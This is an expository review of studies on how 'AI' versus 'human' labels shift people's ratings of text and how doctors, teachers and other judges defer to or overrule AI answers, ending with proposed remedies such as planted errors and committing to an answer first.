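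A label experiment can also separate the effect of AI style from the effect of the word "AI". *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) describes an experiment with 285 people in the United States. The researchers wrote financial advice with the same facts, numbers and recommendation in three styles: neutral and analytical for an AI, structured around principles for an expert, and chatty for a member of an online community. Some participants saw swapped labels, such as AI-style advice attributed to an expert. The styles are based on the researchers' idea of how each source writes, so a real adviser might not write like the expert version.

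### Penalty or bonus

Suppose readers give an answer about the swim race an average of 4.0 out of 5 when they think a professor wrote it and 3.6 when they think an AI did. The gap of 0.4 could be a penalty for AI or a bonus for humans. To find out, researchers need a group that sees no label. If r_H, r_A and r_0 are the average ratings with a human label, an AI label and no label, then

r_H − r_A = (r_H − r_0) + (r_0 − r_A)

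The first bracket is the human bonus and the second is the AI penalty. If the unlabelled group gives 3.6, the whole gap is a human bonus, and if it gives 4.0, the whole gap is an AI penalty. Writers who used AI can avoid the penalty by hiding that they used it, but to get the bonus they must falsely claim that a person wrote the text.

Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline distinguished favouring human work from being averse to AI work in 2023, when most related research assumed that people were averse to algorithms. They had professional writers and ChatGPT, running GPT-4, produce advertisements and campaign messages. Readers who did not know the source rated the AI's work higher. Telling readers the source narrowed the gap but did not reverse it, because they rated the same text higher when they learned that a human expert had written it. Learning that an AI was involved did not change their ratings.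 Zhang and Gosline called this human favouritism. GPT-4 is long out of date, and readers' attitudes to AI may have changed since the study, but later studies have found the same pattern.

In 2025 Zhu and colleagues labelled pairs of texts, which is closer to an ordinary side-by-side comparison. Their raters read human and AI versions of rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive writing. The raters could not tell which version was which when the texts were unlabelled, but once labels were added they favoured the text marked as human by more than 30% on the study's preference score. They still did so when the researchers swapped the labels so that the AI's text was marked as human.

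The swap shows that judges were following the label, but not whether they were rewarding the human label or punishing the AI label, since either would lead them to choose the same text. To find out which, researchers could label only one text in each pair. If judges chose a text marked as human over an unmarked one but had no preference between an unmarked text and one marked as AI, that would be evidence that they reward the human label.

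Even an unlabelled group isn't a perfectly neutral baseline, because its members will form their own ideas about who wrote the text. Suppose a share q of them assume that an AI wrote it and rate it accordingly, and the rest assume that a person did. Then

r_0 = q·r_A + (1 − q)·r_H

and the apparent human bonus is q times the full gap. In this model, a bonus that accounts for 80% of the gap may mean only that 80% of the unlabelled group suspected an AI. As people come to expect AI writing everywhere, an AI penalty could turn into a human bonus on paper without anyone's attitude changing.

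### Faulty arguments with a human label

Most label experiments report one average rating, which doesn't show whether a label helps good and bad work equally. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested this with comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as the argument that people in Nepal should keep to the tradition because fear of snakes has long saved lives there. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, but the researchers randomly assigned 505 American participants to see one of four labels or none. Each participant rated the logic of 32 comments from 1 to 5.

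| Label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

The last column shows the penalty participants gave a comment for faulty reasoning. It was 1.47 points with no label and 1.28 with an AI label, but only 0.42 with a human label. Participants rated sound comments about the same whatever the label, so the human label raised ratings almost only for fallacious comments. There was no sign that the AI label lowered ratings, since fallacious comments scored slightly higher with it than with no label, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.518).

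The human label added about 0.4 points on average across all the comments, but it could matter much more when a sound AI answer is compared with a faulty human one. Without labels, sound comments led faulty ones by 1.47 points. When the sound comment was marked as AI and the faulty one as human, the lead was only 0.46. These figures only roughly indicate what would happen in a side-by-side comparison, because each participant saw only one label and never had to choose between an AI and a person.

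It seems unlikely that the unlabelled participants simply assumed an AI was writing, because in the model above almost all of them would have had to think so, and the comments were laid out like those on a news site. People may instead distrust text when nobody says where it came from. The unlabelled commenter received the lowest trust score, 2.83 out of 5, against 2.93 for the AI and 3.69 for the human, and participants ranked "no disclosure" as their least preferred source. On this reading, the human label reassures readers that someone stands behind the argument, and they stop looking for faults in it.

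The time participants took fits that explanation. Those who saw either of the mainly human labels spent about 25 minutes on the comments, while the others spent more than 28. They were about as confident in their ratings as the others, so they apparently did not notice that they were doing worse. Nahar and colleagues attribute the shorter time to less careful thought, which is plausible, but these participants may also have finished sooner because they found fewer faults to think about.

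The result held among the 415 participants who correctly remembered their label. The effect is surprisingly large compared with most of the label effects described below. The online participants judged short comments just after reading an introduction to fallacies, and half the comments were faulty, which is presumably more than on a real news site. For these reasons, the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

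Nahar and colleagues gave the same task to three automated judges, whose ratings changed much less with the label than people's did. With no label, people separated sound comments from faulty ones better than any of the models did. The penalty was 1.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.80 for GPT-5.2 and 0.74 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When comments were labeled as human, people did worse than all three models. Automated judges may therefore be a useful check when human judges know the source, but hiding the source from people worked better in this study.

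The labels also had some effect on the models. All three rated sound comments 0.2 to 0.3 points lower with an AI label than with no label. The label's overall effect was significant, but no difference between any two labels was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These results hint at an AI penalty in automated judges, even though such judges favored AI-written text in the physics proposals.

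### What patients and the public do with labelled advice

People rate medical advice somewhat higher when they think a person wrote it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* describes an experiment in which about 1,050 people saw advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI or a human working with an AI. They rated human-labelled advice 0.28 standard deviations more reliable and 0.27 standard deviations more empathic than AI-labelled advice. The label didn't affect how easy they found the advice to understand. A second study found the same pattern. All three groups saw a label, so these comparisons can't show whether the human label raised ratings, the AI label lowered them, or both.

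A difference of 0.28 standard deviations would roughly lower an AI answer's win rate from 50% without labels to about 42% with them, or from 75% to about 68%. This estimate assumes that ratings follow a bell curve and that a judge's choice is as variable as two separate people's ratings. A label effect of this size could therefore reverse a close result but not a lead like the one in the law study. The effect could be larger in a real paired comparison, because judges see both labels at once and may treat the contrast as a reason to choose.

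If recognising AI style had the same effect on the annotators who compared answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, full blinding would have raised the AI's win rate from 60% to about 68%. But people judging posts on such sites may care less than patients do about who wrote them.

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports a close result that did change when the source was disclosed. Participants read advice on ethical dilemmas from an AI and from a human expert and rated its usefulness on a seven-point scale. When they could see the source, they rated the expert's advice 0.28 points higher. When they couldn't, they rated the AI's 0.11 points higher, a difference that was not significant. Disclosure shifted the comparison by 0.39 points, enough to turn rough parity into a clear but small lead for the expert. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs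 repeating, and the shift alone doesn't show whether the expert's ratings rose or the AI's fell.

Labels may affect what people say about advice more than what they would do with it. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, about 1,500 participants read advice attributed to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. The stated source accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible they found the advice, after allowing for the other factors in the experiment, and about 1% of the variation in whether they thought the person in the story should follow it. Whether the advice was intuitive affected credibility about as much as the source did.

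### What doctors do with it

Doctors normally know who is advising them, so the effect of the label matters in practice. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study of internal medicine faculty, published in October. The physicians rated consultation advice from an AI as highly as advice from human specialists, and they adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was an AI or a human.

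Adoption is a better measure than a rating because it is closer to what happens to a patient. The finding eases the worry that doctors will reject sound advice when they learn that it came from an AI, but it doesn't show that the doctors evaluated the advice well. If both kinds of advice were equally good, doctors would adopt them at the same rate whether they checked everything carefully or checked nothing.

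In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (*PLOS Digital Health*, 2026), Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues also found little difference between ratings made with and without knowledge of the source. In the first stage, physicians put 25 clinical dilemmas to three AI systems and rated the answers, knowing where they came from. In the second, the same physicians rated answers by an AI or a human without being told which had written them. Across 100 responses, the median scores in the two stages were similar (p = 0.90).

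This is weaker evidence about labels than it appears. The physicians used the AI systems themselves in the first stage, and the second stage included human answers, so more changed between the stages than whether the physicians knew the source. Doctors might rate an answer lower because they distrust AI but higher because they asked the question themselves, and the two effects could cancel out. A p-value of 0.90 also does not show that the scores were the same. If scores had a standard deviation of one point and each stage supplied half the responses, the difference in averages would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points either way, which is wide enough to include label effects as large as those found among the public.

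The study did not evaluate clinical accuracy, according to its abstract. But MedINT's *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026), a press release from a company whose clinical team took part in the research, says the findings reveal that AI systems often miss important clinical details. It also says that physicians' satisfaction was unrelated to factual accuracy. The abstract reports only that satisfaction was unrelated to the accuracy and relevance of the literature the answers cited, and an answer can give correct advice while citing the wrong paper. MedINT sells a system that helps clinicians verify sources, so it benefits from the broader claim. The narrower finding still suggests that the physicians' ratings did not indicate whether an answer's references supported it.

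Other studies of doctors differ on the direction of the label effect. In *Do as AI say*, physicians showed neither an aversion to diagnostic advice labelled as AI nor a preference for it. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated the quality of advice higher when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human radiologist. All the advice was correct, so the experiment can't show whether the AI label would also have made bad advice more convincing. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, psychiatrists instead preferred human-derived support for decisions about treating depression.

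### Why the effect varies

The task probably explains part of this disagreement. Finding an abnormality on an X-ray is a narrow visual problem that many doctors expect software to handle well. Treating depression depends on knowing the patient, and people may think advice on an ethical dilemma should come from someone who has faced one. If a label works by setting judges' expectations, it should help whichever source has the better reputation for the task. The direction of most of these results fits this explanation, but the studies also differ in their judges, wording and dates, so it remains a guess.

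The label's effect also depends on which quality is being rated. Readers of medical advice could see for themselves whether it was clear, and the label did not affect their clarity ratings, but they couldn't see whether it was reliable. When rating empathy, readers in different groups may have been answering different questions. The words were equally warm under every label, but a reader may reasonably think that only a person can care about a patient. The label is relevant to whether the author cares, but not to whether the wording is kind.

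Higher stakes could strengthen or weaken the label's effect. A doctor deciding on a dangerous treatment has more reason to examine the advice itself, which should make the label matter less, but also more reason to want somebody accountable behind it, which should make the label matter more. Comparing a study of news comments with a study of medical consultations can't show how stakes change the effect, because almost everything else differs too. Researchers would have to keep the advice fixed, tell some judges that a mistake would be trivial and others that it could be fatal, and vary the label within both groups.

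Expertise should reduce the label's influence when it lets judges check the answer. The internal medicine faculty, who treated advice from both sources alike, fit this idea, but the psychiatrists apparently do not. Specialists may also have firmer views about what machines can't do because they know the subject well. Experience with AI is separate from expertise in the subject. Nahar and colleagues recorded how much their participants knew about AI and used it, and their conclusions held when they accounted for this. Differences in experience between the groups therefore don't explain the result, but heavy users and novices may still react to labels differently.

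Small changes to a label can also matter. Participants treated news comments labelled "human with AI assistance" almost the same as purely human ones, and those labelled "AI with human assistance" like an AI's. When asked what the labels meant, they took the first to mean a person's ideas polished by an AI and the second to mean an AI's ideas refined by a person. Readers of medical advice, however, rated "human + AI" no higher than AI alone. Perhaps the plus sign left it unclear whose judgement the advice reflected, or patients object to any AI involvement in a diagnosis but not in a news comment. As more professionals draft their work with AI, results for purely human and purely AI labels will apply to fewer of the answers people read.

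### When a label is useful information

A judge can be influenced by a label without being biased. Suppose one source makes serious errors in 20% of its answers and another in 5%, and a reader notices half of each source's errors. Of the answers in which the reader notices no error, about 11% of the first source's still contain one, compared with fewer than 3% of the second's. A sensible reader would therefore trust the second source's answer more, even if the two answers were identical.

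This defence works only when the reader can't check everything and the source's reputation is accurate. It doesn't apply to the fallacious comments, where the whole argument was on the page and the label carried no information about its logic. It would apply to a patient reading about a drug she has never heard of. Label experiments on medical advice therefore measure a mixture of prejudice and reasonable inference, and a gap between labels doesn't show how much of each.

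### Uses for unblinded comparisons

An unblinded comparison can be good evidence of how people will receive an AI's text, though it is poor evidence of whether the text is better. If a clinic plans to tell patients that an AI drafted its replies, their reactions to labelled replies are more relevant than their reactions to anonymous ones. The clinic may want to run both comparisons. If patients preferred the AI's replies in 70% of blind comparisons and 60% of labelled ones, the ten-point drop would be the effect of disclosure, and the clinic might try to reduce it by explaining how a doctor checks each reply.

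Researchers sometimes defend an unblinded win for the AI by arguing that the judges were probably prejudiced against it, so its true lead must be larger. To argue this, they have to know whether the AI label raises or lowers scores for those judges and that task. The argument is reasonable for readers like those who rated the medical advice, but it would fail for the doctors reading X-rays, whose preference for the AI label would have inflated the AI's score.

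Knowing the source can also help judges look for the right mistakes. A law professor who learns that an AI wrote an answer may check whether the cases it cites exist, while in a colleague's hurried answer she might look for a forgotten exception. A study could have her choose blind first, then tell her the sources and let her revise her choice with a written reason. Revisions that cite a specific error would show what the blind comparison missed. If judges often switched without finding an error, the difference between their two sets of votes would mostly measure the label's effect on them.

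## Studies of judges who give way to the machine's answer

To measure how much judges defer to an AI, researchers have to find or create cases where the AI is wrong. When its answer is right, a judge who checks it carefully votes the same way as one who simply trusts it.

### A judge who always sides with the AI

Suppose an AI and a person answer the same yes-or-no questions. The AI is right 85% of the time and the person 70%, independently of each other. They disagree whenever exactly one is right. Only the AI is right on 0.85 × 0.30 = 25.5% of the questions, and only the person on 0.15 × 0.70 = 10.5%. They disagree on 36% of the questions, and the AI is right in 25.5/36, or about 71%, of those disagreements.

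A judge who can't check the answers does well to side with the AI every time, because she will usually be right. But she will then report that the AI won every disagreement. She would report the same for an AI that was right only 60% of the time, even though it would actually lose 61% of its disagreements with the person it was compared with. Her verdicts no longer depend on the answers, so the comparison doesn't measure anything.

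| How the judge decides | Sides with the AI when it is right | Sides with the AI when it is wrong | Reported win rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the AI | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| Picks the AI at random 71% of the time | 71% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Checks, but misses many errors | 90% | 60% | 81% | 75% |
| Checks perfectly | 100% | 0% | 71% | 100% |

The judge who picks at random reports the same win rate as the judge who checks perfectly, so even an accurate win rate doesn't show that anyone checked. Judges' picks in the cases where the AI is wrong show whether they checked.

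The 71% figure depends on the AI and the person making mistakes independently. If some questions are hard for both, so that both are wrong on 10% of questions instead of 4.5%, they disagree less often and the AI is right in 80% of the disagreements. A judge who can't check the answers then has even more reason to side with the AI.

### Doctors who answered first

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After answering each one, they saw the answer chosen by CORA, a system built on the language model Llama-4 Scout, along with passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They said whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. This is nearly a side-by-side comparison, except that the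 physicians were judging their own answers and knew which answer was the machine's.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 171 decisions the physician was wrong and CORA was right, and she switched to its answer in 110 of them (64%), which is warranted reliance. In 48 decisions the physician was right and CORA was wrong, and she gave up her correct answer in 17 (35%). The large gain in accuracy hides those 17 cases because CORA was right far more often than it was wrong.

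The cited passages seemed to matter a lot. Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions when they thought at least one passage supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they thought none did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously.

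The rate at which people adopt an AI's errors means little unless it is calculated only over cases where the AI was wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists adopted an AI's error in only 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so the pathologists adopted its error in 10% of the readings where they could have.

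A judge can also reach the same wrong verdict as the AI without deferring to it. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by asking 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public whether examples of praise for a student followed a set of guidelines. GPT-4's verdict was right on 16 of every 20 examples. On the examples where it was wrong, tutors who couldn't see its verdict were wrong 52% of the time, and the public 54%. Showing them the verdict raised these figures to 66% and 76%. The AI's influence therefore accounts for about 14 points among the tutors and 22 among the public, and the rest of the errors come from hard examples.

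When they could see GPT-4's verdict, the tutors were right on 70% of all the examples and the public on 74%. Copying GPT-4 every time would have scored 80%, so it was the best strategy for getting the examples right, but it would have been useless for finding out how good GPT-4 was.

Not all professionals favour the machine's answer. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average.

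### Greek teachers and a wrong mark

None of these studies shows whether people give way to a machine more than they would to a colleague who made the same mistake. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's five answers, a list of which were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The proposed mark was either too harsh, because the student had four correct answers and deserved an 8, or too lenient, because the student had one correct answer and deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI had proposed the mark, and the teacher then gave their own.

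The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. For harsh marks, the average gap was 1.38 points when the label named a colleague and 1.58 when it named an AI, a difference of 14%. The published figure of 22% comes from a difference of 0.30 points after adjusting for characteristics such as the teacher's subject, county and experience. The 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 0.10 to 0.50 points, so its direction is more certain than its size.

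For lenient marks, the gap was 1.93 points with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label, not a significant difference. The interval around the adjusted difference is wide (from −0.63 to 0.41), so this result alone can't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, when Goulas and colleagues analysed both groups together, the effect of the label differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

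The AI label explains only a small part of the error the teachers left uncorrected. Their marks were well over a point from the fair mark on average even when they thought a colleague had proposed the 5, although the list reduced the task to simple arithmetic. Perhaps any proposed mark pulls people towards it, or perhaps many teachers disagree with scoring the work strictly by the number of correct answers. A group that marked the work without seeing a proposed mark would have helped separate these explanations.

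The paper's explanation of the label effect is also weak. Goulas and colleagues argue that a harsh AI seemed competent, and they attribute about 73% of the effect to perceived ability. But their figures show that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human marker, whether the marks were harsh or lenient. Lower perceived ability could widen the gap only if teachers corrected a marker less when they thought it less able, which is the opposite of deference. The teachers also rated the marker's ability after giving their own marks, so their decisions may have shaped the ratings.

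The label's effect on harsh marks was significant among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who called themselves good with technology, but not among their counterparts. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, co-author Rigissa Megalokonomou suggests that the people promoting AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. That is possible, but the researchers advise caution in comparing the groups because some intervals overlap.

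The teachers in this study saw only one proposed mark, so they were not comparing answers side by side. The study is still relevant to comparisons in which judges know the sources, especially when the answers are themselves assessments, such as peer reviews. Judges might object less to an unfairly harsh review from an AI than to one from a colleague.

### Experts who notice an error but don't change their rating

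In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had twelve people with teaching experience rate twelve educational videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In the first round, they rated the videos on their own. In the second, they saw an AI's score for each quality with its reasons, said how far they agreed with it, and could revise their own score. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, and 26 of these errors passed their checks.

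The experts disagreed with the planted errors 44% of the time and with correct scores 10% of the time. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They also caught more of the scores that were too high (51%) than of those that were too low (40%). That difference could be chance, since only 9 of the planted scores were too high and 17 too low, but it is consistent with the Greek teachers' greater tolerance of harsh marks from an AI.

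The experts did not usually give way to the errors they missed. They revised only 21% of their 312 ratings on the planted errors, and 17% of those revisions, or about 11 ratings, moved towards the wrong score. If the researchers had only asked whether the AI's scores seemed acceptable, the experts would have appeared to give way to most of the errors. But the researchers also had the experts' own ratings, which the errors barely affected.

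Experts were equally slow to accept good advice, revising only 17% of their ratings when the AI's score was correct. One video on meiosis, a form of cell division, placed DNA copying at the wrong stage. All twelve experts had accepted this as essentially correct, though one said they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI spotted the mistake. Changing a rating because of the AI's comment would have been warranted reliance, even for an expert who couldn't check the biology.

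The experts' average error on scores that the researchers hadn't altered fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessments. But one researcher had set the "correct" scores after reading the AI's comments. The improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against the experts' own first-round consensus. The experts' greater agreement in the second round isn't independent evidence that the AI helped, although Dong and colleagues treat it as such, because people who move towards the same AI score will agree more whether the score is right or wrong.

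Like the physicians, these experts compared the AI's answer with their own, so the set-up is closer to a side-by-side comparison than the Greek experiment was. But a judge may defend her own score more firmly than she would a stranger's.

### When rejecting the AI's answer takes more work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI", and participants judged whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, with errors modelled on those that language models make. When a figure was wrong, half the participants only had to say so, while the others also had to enter the right one.

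Having to enter the right figure made people more reluctant to reject the AI's figures. They rejected fewer of the wrong ones, but also fewer of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though the difference disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents the drop in rejections as a harmful shortcut.

The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they couldn't recognise without understanding the reporting rules. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Nor did it matter whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong.

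Participants accepted or rejected a single figure, so this was not a side-by-side comparison either. Everyone also saw the AI label, so the experiment can't show whether they would have trusted a person's figures less. It still suggests that in side-by-side studies, voting for either answer should take the same amount of work. If judges had to justify a vote against the AI but not a vote for it, the AI would gain votes from people who wanted to finish sooner.

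### When the AI contradicts the answer key

An answer key is a human answer that everyone agrees in advance to treat as right. When a strong AI's answer contradicts it, someone has to decide which to trust. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists settle many such disputes on six benchmarks. On four of them, reviewers read each question that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed, the model's answer, and the reference solution. The comparison was side by side but not blind, and reviewers could also decide that both answers were right or that the question had no proper answer.

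Of 308 apparent errors across the six benchmarks, the reviewers attributed 194 to a faulty question or reference solution, 95 to a grader that had rejected a correct answer, and 19 to the model. One question asked how long an electron took to reach a detector but gave neither its speed nor the distance. The answer key gave 33 nanoseconds, while the model answered that the time could not be determined from the information given. In another case, the grading software gave the model no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18.

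The physicists may have been deferring to the model. On those four benchmarks, the reviewers were PhD students who also saw a preliminary review written by an AI. Two reviewers examined 196 of the questions and disagreed about 56. In 34 of those disagreements, both thought the model was right and differed only over whether to blame the benchmark or the grader. In the other 22, they disagreed about whether the model was wrong. This is somewhat reassuring, although two reviewers who read the same AI-written review could share its mistakes.

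The other two benchmarks provide better evidence. For these, specialists were asked to outline their own approach before reading a reference solution. They could use AI tools but had to verify the results themselves. They attributed 51 errors to the benchmarks and 7 to the model, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the AI-written reviews.

The corrected scores on the first four benchmarks probably still overstate the model's accuracy. Reviewers examined only questions the model had apparently failed, so answers that matched a wrong key still counted as correct. CMT-Benchmark, one of the other two, avoids this problem because specialists reviewed all 50 questions and kept 49, after repairing 29 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on it rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

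The better an AI gets, the more often a flawed answer key is wrong when the two disagree. Suppose a key to yes-or-no questions is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the AI's. An AI that is right 70% of the time would be right in 21% of its disagreements with the key, while one that is right 95% of the time would be right in 68%. With the stronger AI, a benchmark's owner has good reason to re-examine every answer on which the AI and the key disagree, but she would still be wrong in about a third of those cases if she always ruled for the AI.

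Agreement among several AI systems doesn't prove their answer is right. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of medical exam questions in which Claude Opus 5.5 looked for faults in the answer keys without seeing other models' answers. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, re-examined each objection. On 94 questions, all twelve tested models had missed the keyed answer and at least eight had given the same alternative. An objection to the key survived review for 59 of these questions. For the other 35, no objection survived, so the audit gave no reason to side with the models against the key. Clinicians still need to review the objections because the audit relied on AI.

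Models often share mistakes, as *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found with questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64 to 74% of the time, compared with 26 to 27% when the researchers shuffled the pairings between questions. Eight models that agree may therefore provide much less evidence than eight independent experts who agree.

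Some disputes can be settled without trusting an AI. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports that a program for generating reference answers to tax problems had left out a rule that an amount can't fall below zero. Restoring the rule and recalculating changed 27 of the 300 answers. Anyone can repeat that calculation, whereas a dispute over which of two treatments is better may depend on whom the judge believes.

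### Doctors who tried to improve the AI's answers

Physicians can also judge an AI's answer by editing it. OpenAI tried this for HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark that scores replies in medical conversations against detailed criteria written with physicians. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians who wrote replies without help scored lowest. Physicians who started from AI answers improved those from models available in September 2024, but not those from the April 2025 models.

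The newer answers may have had little room for improvement. But the physicians may also have left mistakes in place because the answers sounded authoritative, or made useful changes that the criteria didn't cover. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations. GPT-4.1 graded each reply separately against the criteria, so this wasn't a side-by-side comparison.

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for the last two explanations. In the study, nine ophthalmologists edited an AI's draft answers to questions about cataract surgery. The drafts were generally accurate, but the doctors sometimes let errors through. Much of their editing adapted general advice to local practice and to what their patients expected. Such changes would benefit a patient at that hospital, but could easily earn no credit on a benchmark that OpenAI built with doctors from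 sixty countries.

OpenAI has since published a harder version, HealthBench Professional. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 on it, against 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians. The ordinary version of GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, so most of the lead came with the clinical product. Haste is less likely to explain these physicians' results than those of the Reddit volunteers. But these physicians wrote their own replies, so their score doesn't show whether they could have improved GPT-5.4's replies or would have noticed its mistakes.

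Researchers could plant errors in the machine's answers to see whether the physicians editing them are deferring, but they would also need to count the errors that the physicians introduce. An unchanged score could mean that the physicians changed nothing, or that they introduced as many errors as they fixed.

### Rating a text and overruling a verdict

The Greek teachers corrected the AI marker's harsh marks less than the human marker's, even though they rated the AI marker less favourably. Leaving more of an AI's harsh mark in place therefore need not conflict with the label experiments, which found that people usually rate a text the same or lower when they think an AI wrote it.

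A low opinion of a source doesn't necessarily reduce its influence. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policy, some labeled as written by an AI and others as written by a human expert. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, the messages shifted people's views by almost ten percentage points on average with either label, although most participants believed the label.

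Overruling a verdict also requires more of a judge than rating a text. She can take a point off an AI's answer because it feels impersonal, without identifying a mistake. To overrule a diagnosis or a mark, she has to believe it is wrong, replace it and take responsibility for the result. If she is unsure, the easiest option is to leave it alone.

Wrong advice can have a large effect on people who must reach their own verdict. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists deliberately wrong AI suggestions on 12 of 40 mammograms. The rate of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The paper also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice made physicians less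 accurate whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person. Much of the apparent deference to machines may therefore be deference to advice in general.

Choosing between two answers falls somewhere between rating an answer and overruling it. To choose the human answer, the judge still has to decide against the machine, but she has an alternative in front of her, and neither answer is the default. Judges might therefore defer to the machine less in side-by-side comparisons than in the Greek experiment or the emissions task. This is only a guess, since those experiments didn't offer a rival answer.

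### Remedies

One remedy is to have judges commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. In a side-by-side comparison, a law professor would note the rule and its main exception before reading the two answers. Researchers need this record to tell whether she changed her mind after reading them or was mistaken from the start.

It is less clear that committing to an answer first makes judges more resistant to wrong answers. The physicians who used CORA had committed first, and still gave up 35% of their correct answers when CORA disagreed. The video experts had also committed first and rarely changed their answers, but neither study included a group that saw the AI's answer first. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources.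 Committing first could also introduce a bias, because a judge may favour whichever answer resembles her own.

Mixing planted errors with correct answers, as in the video study, measures deference directly. Suppose judges object to 44% of an AI's errors and 10% of its correct answers, as the video experts did. About three quarters of their objections would be justified if the AI were wrong 40% of the time, but only about a third if it were wrong 10% of the time. As AI systems improve, even fairly good judges will find that most of their objections are mistaken, which gives them a sensible reason to stop objecting.

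The result depends on which errors researchers plant. The emissions checkers would have looked vigilant if the only errors had been mistyped digits, and careless if the only errors had been misapplied rules. The number of errors matters too, because judges who notice many may become more suspicious than they would be in an ordinary comparison.

Judges often have no time to check facts, so someone else could verify the factual claims in both answers against outside sources and show judges the results before they vote. None of the experiments above tested this, but several suggest that the AI's own explanations are a poor substitute. When GPT-4 gave written reasons for its verdicts on praise, people followed its wrong verdicts more often. According to *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues found that visual explanations did not remove a biased AI's harm to clinicians' accuracy. CORA's citations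 apparently made its wrong answers harder to resist. The fact-checker should also check whether a cited passage establishes the claim, because a passage about the right disease can still fail to support the diagnosis.

Giving judges more time may limit the damage from wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the effect of giving way to wrong AI advice seemed more severe when pathologists were under time pressure, but they did not give way significantly more often. They gave way in only about 7% of cases, so the study could easily have missed a difference in frequency.

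Warnings have had mixed results. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had been warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of those who hadn't. These are self-reports, though, and don't show whether people caught a particular error. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which flawed suggestions from a language model reduced participants' accuracy even though they had been trained in AI. Choosing sceptical judges also has mixed effects. In the emissions task, people with a low opinion of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. A panel of such judges might lower the AI's win rate in a side-by-side comparison partly because they dislike AI.

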